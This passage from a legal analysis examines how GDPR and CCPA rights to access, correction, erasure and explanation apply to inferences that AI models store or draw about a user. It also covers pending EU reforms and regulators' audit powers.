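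Marta's case is harder if the record reads "probably low income, 60% confidence", because the company could reply that this accurately records its system's guess. *Nowak* gives that reply some support. The Court said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's actual evaluation, and that candidates couldn't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers. But it also said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A company that uses the guess to advise Marta about money would struggle to claim that it is merely a historical record. No ruling settles this for AI profiles. Marta can at least ask the company to add her own statement, because Article 16 also covers incomplete data.

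A user can have data erased under Article 17 only on certain grounds, such as that the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. If the assistant's memory relies on her consent, she can withdraw that consent. If the company relies instead on its "legitimate interests", she can object, and the company must stop processing the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

If a user successfully objects to profiling of her finances, that may help her more than a deletion, because the objection would also apply if the background process drew the same conclusion again. If the company uses a topic like "budget groceries" to target direct marketing at her and she objects, it has to stop, whatever its reasons.

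A false stored memory is much easier to correct than a false statement generated by the model itself, because the company can find the memory and change it. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error. In 2025 it complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the convicted murderer of two of his children. Neither statement came from a memory file. It remains disputed how much retraining or filtering the duty of accuracy requires for outputs that don't come from stored memories.

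### Sensitive conclusions and automated decisions

The GDPR gives extra protection to special-category data, such as data about health or sexual orientation. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partners' names. The CJEU held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data, because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. A year later, in a case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

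A false inference that Marta is pregnant therefore gets the same protection as a true one, and the company needs a specific legal ground, such as her explicit consent, to process it. It is less clear how far this protection extends. Almost any long chat history would let someone infer something sensitive, and treating every such history as sensitive data could make an assistant's ordinary memory very hard to run lawfully.

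Other cases concern automated decisions. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The full judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), adds that a complex formula isn't enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. To tell her that, the company would run a paired test using its own access to the system.

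A company can't avoid disclosure simply by calling its method a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must show the claimed secret to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see.

This right applies only to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal to sell Marta a phone contract could qualify. Listing only cheap contracts probably wouldn't, although it too may leave her with a worse phone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has not ruled out that a recommender system's choice of content could qualify, notably when the consequences are serious (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). Those guidelines concern online platforms, so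 they apply to many assistants only by analogy.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU data protection law protects people poorly against inferences. As they read the cases, the CJEU had mostly limited it to whether a company may use its input data, and left the accuracy of the company's conclusions to other laws. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk cases, where an inference invades privacy or could damage a reputation, is hard to verify, and is used in important decisions.

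Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why the inference is relevant to the purpose. It would also have to show that its data and methods are statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. In Marta's case, the company would have to defend inferring her income from late rent and cheap meals before that inference affected anything important.

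EU law doesn't give users a right to have inferences about them justified in advance. Rulings since this right was proposed have weakened some of the case for it, because *F.F.* brought assessments within the definition of personal data and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthened the right to an explanation. A regulator might secure much of the remaining protection through the GDPR's existing requirements of fairness and accuracy. Applying the right to every inference would also be impractical, since an assistant may draw dozens of small ones in one chat and nobody could justify each in advance. Limiting it to high-risk inferences answers part of this objection, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify, and the risk depends on how an inference is used. For example, a guess about income can be harmless in a meal plan but harm the user in a loan application.

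The main objection for Marta is that a reasonable inference can still be false. A company might persuade a regulator that its method is reliable enough, yet the method could be wrong about her. Being able to challenge an inference afterwards would help her more than having the company justify it beforehand, but that overlaps heavily with the right to correction she already has. The proposal's main contribution is to make companies measure their error rates, which one user's correction can't do.

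### California

If Marta lived in California, she would rely on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to larger businesses. The Act's definition of personal information, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022), explicitly includes inferences that a business uses "to create a profile about a consumer". In the EU, the CJEU had to work out case by case whether inferences count as personal data.

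The text of the CCPA left it unclear whether the right to know covers inferences that a business generates internally. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), from the California Attorney General's office, concluded that it does. Reed Smith's *CCPA's "right to know" includes inferences drawn from personal information* explains that the right covers an inference if the business derived it from personal information and uses it to create a profile. The personal information need not have come from the consumer.

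The opinion doesn't require a business to disclose trade secrets. But IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022) reports that a business that withholds inferences for this reason has to prove its claim. A company could probably protect the method that produced "is on a tight budget", but that sentence about Marta seems much less likely to be a trade secret. The opinion is persuasive rather than binding, so a court could disagree.

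Not all of California's other rights are as broad as the right to know. Consumers can correct inaccurate information that a business *maintains*, which seems to include inferences, but the right to delete covers information that the business collected *from* them, which on its face doesn't. Marta might therefore be able to see and correct the line but have no right to delete it. An amendment in force since 2025 adds that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. Legislators probably had trained models in mind, and it is unclear whether the amendment covers temporary activations.

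### What may change in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a change to the definition of personal data, under which information wouldn't be personal for an organization that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. This would make little difference to Marta's own provider, which knows her account, but it could matter if the provider passed her profile, without her name, to another company. The member states rejected the change in October 2026, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White).

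The Commission's proposal on access requests is a bigger threat to audits. It would let companies refuse or charge for requests they judge abusive, including those made for purposes other than data protection. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports on a trade union institute's study of the possible effect on workers. In 2023, drivers for Uber and Ola won an Amsterdam appeal that forced the companies to disclose personal data and information about certain automated decisions. According to the study, under the proposed rule a company could object that such drivers were gathering evidence for a dispute. A provider might likewise object when people request their chat records to donate them to researchers.

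Governments have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. Repeated requests wouldn't automatically count as excessive, which would protect Marta if she asked for another copy to check that a correction had lasted. The draft would also allow some leftover sensitive data in AI training, but this exception wouldn't cover sensitive data that users give a system while using it.

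A clause on AI has drawn the fiercest criticism. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI". The June draft is milder than that because it keeps the balancing of interests, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the October agreement keeps a right to object. But if noyb is right about how companies would use the clause, Marta would find it harder to argue that a profile was unlawful from the start. None of these GDPR changes is law yet. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the governments come after that.

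Regulators have begun to look at assistant memory directly. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on AI agents. According to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the guidance treats both working memory and long-term memory as places that may hold personal data. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that cover chatbot memory. It planned to adopt them in November, according to Rijo (2026) in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks questioning global technology companies about such products. The Irish regulator is especially important because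 many of these companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland and it leads their supervision.

### How the rules apply to each part of the user model

The table shows Marta's position under current EU law.

| Where the inference sits | Can she get a copy? | Can she correct or erase it? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Yes | Yes if it is false; erasure needs a ground | Largely settled |
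| Synthesized memory | Yes, including what the summary omits | The same, but she may need to object to stop the next rewrite repeating it | Clear in principle, little tested for assistants |
| Provider's classification | Yes for the result; an explanation of the method only for significant automated decisions | She can dispute it, and can always stop its use for direct marketing | Settled for the result, disputed for the explanation |
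| Activations | Probably not | The company usually has no record to change | Untested |

The EDPB advises platforms not to permanently store a user's estimated age if their only justification is the EU's rule on protecting minors online.

There are decent arguments for and against treating activations, the numbers inside the model, as personal data. The GDPR covers any operation on personal data, even if nothing is stored. If activations represent Marta as poor and change the answer she gets, the company is arguably processing an inference about her. The counterargument is that activations aren't information about her until a probe or decoder turns them into words, and that different decoders might produce different words.

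The more practical obstacle is that the activations are gone by the time the company reads Marta's request, and the GDPR doesn't expect companies to keep personal data just to answer future requests. She would have a better case if the company had cached the activations or run a decoder and saved the result. A saved sentence such as "the model assumes this user is poor" would be personal data like any other note, which gives a cautious company a reason not to run a decoder.

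### What regulators can demand

A user's rights cover only data about that user, but national regulators can see more. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can audit a company, get access to its premises and equipment, and order it to provide any information the regulator needs for its work. That includes the instructions that tell a model how to write profiles, the logs linking each line of a profile to a conversation, and the error rates of an age classifier. The regulator could also compare a sample of memory summaries with the underlying store, which would supply the denominator for the completeness score that outsiders can't calculate.

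Based on what it finds, a regulator can also order the company to correct or erase data for everyone affected, ban a kind of processing, and fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Marta can start this process with a free complaint to her national authority, but she can't dictate how deeply it investigates.

It is unclear whether a data protection regulator could make a company record activations and run a decoder on them. The power to demand information is broad, but it is easier to apply to existing records than to ones the company would have to create. The European Commission's AI Office has more technical powers under the EU's AI Act. To evaluate a general-purpose model, it can request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. Rijo reports that a 2026 amendment also gave it exclusive supervision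 of AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Lawmakers designed these powers for checking compliance with the AI Act and investigating large-scale risks, so the office is more likely to test whether a model generally treats poorer users worse than to find out what the model inferred about Marta.

California's privacy agency can audit businesses and subpoena their records. It could use those powers to test a trade-secret claim that a consumer cannot check.
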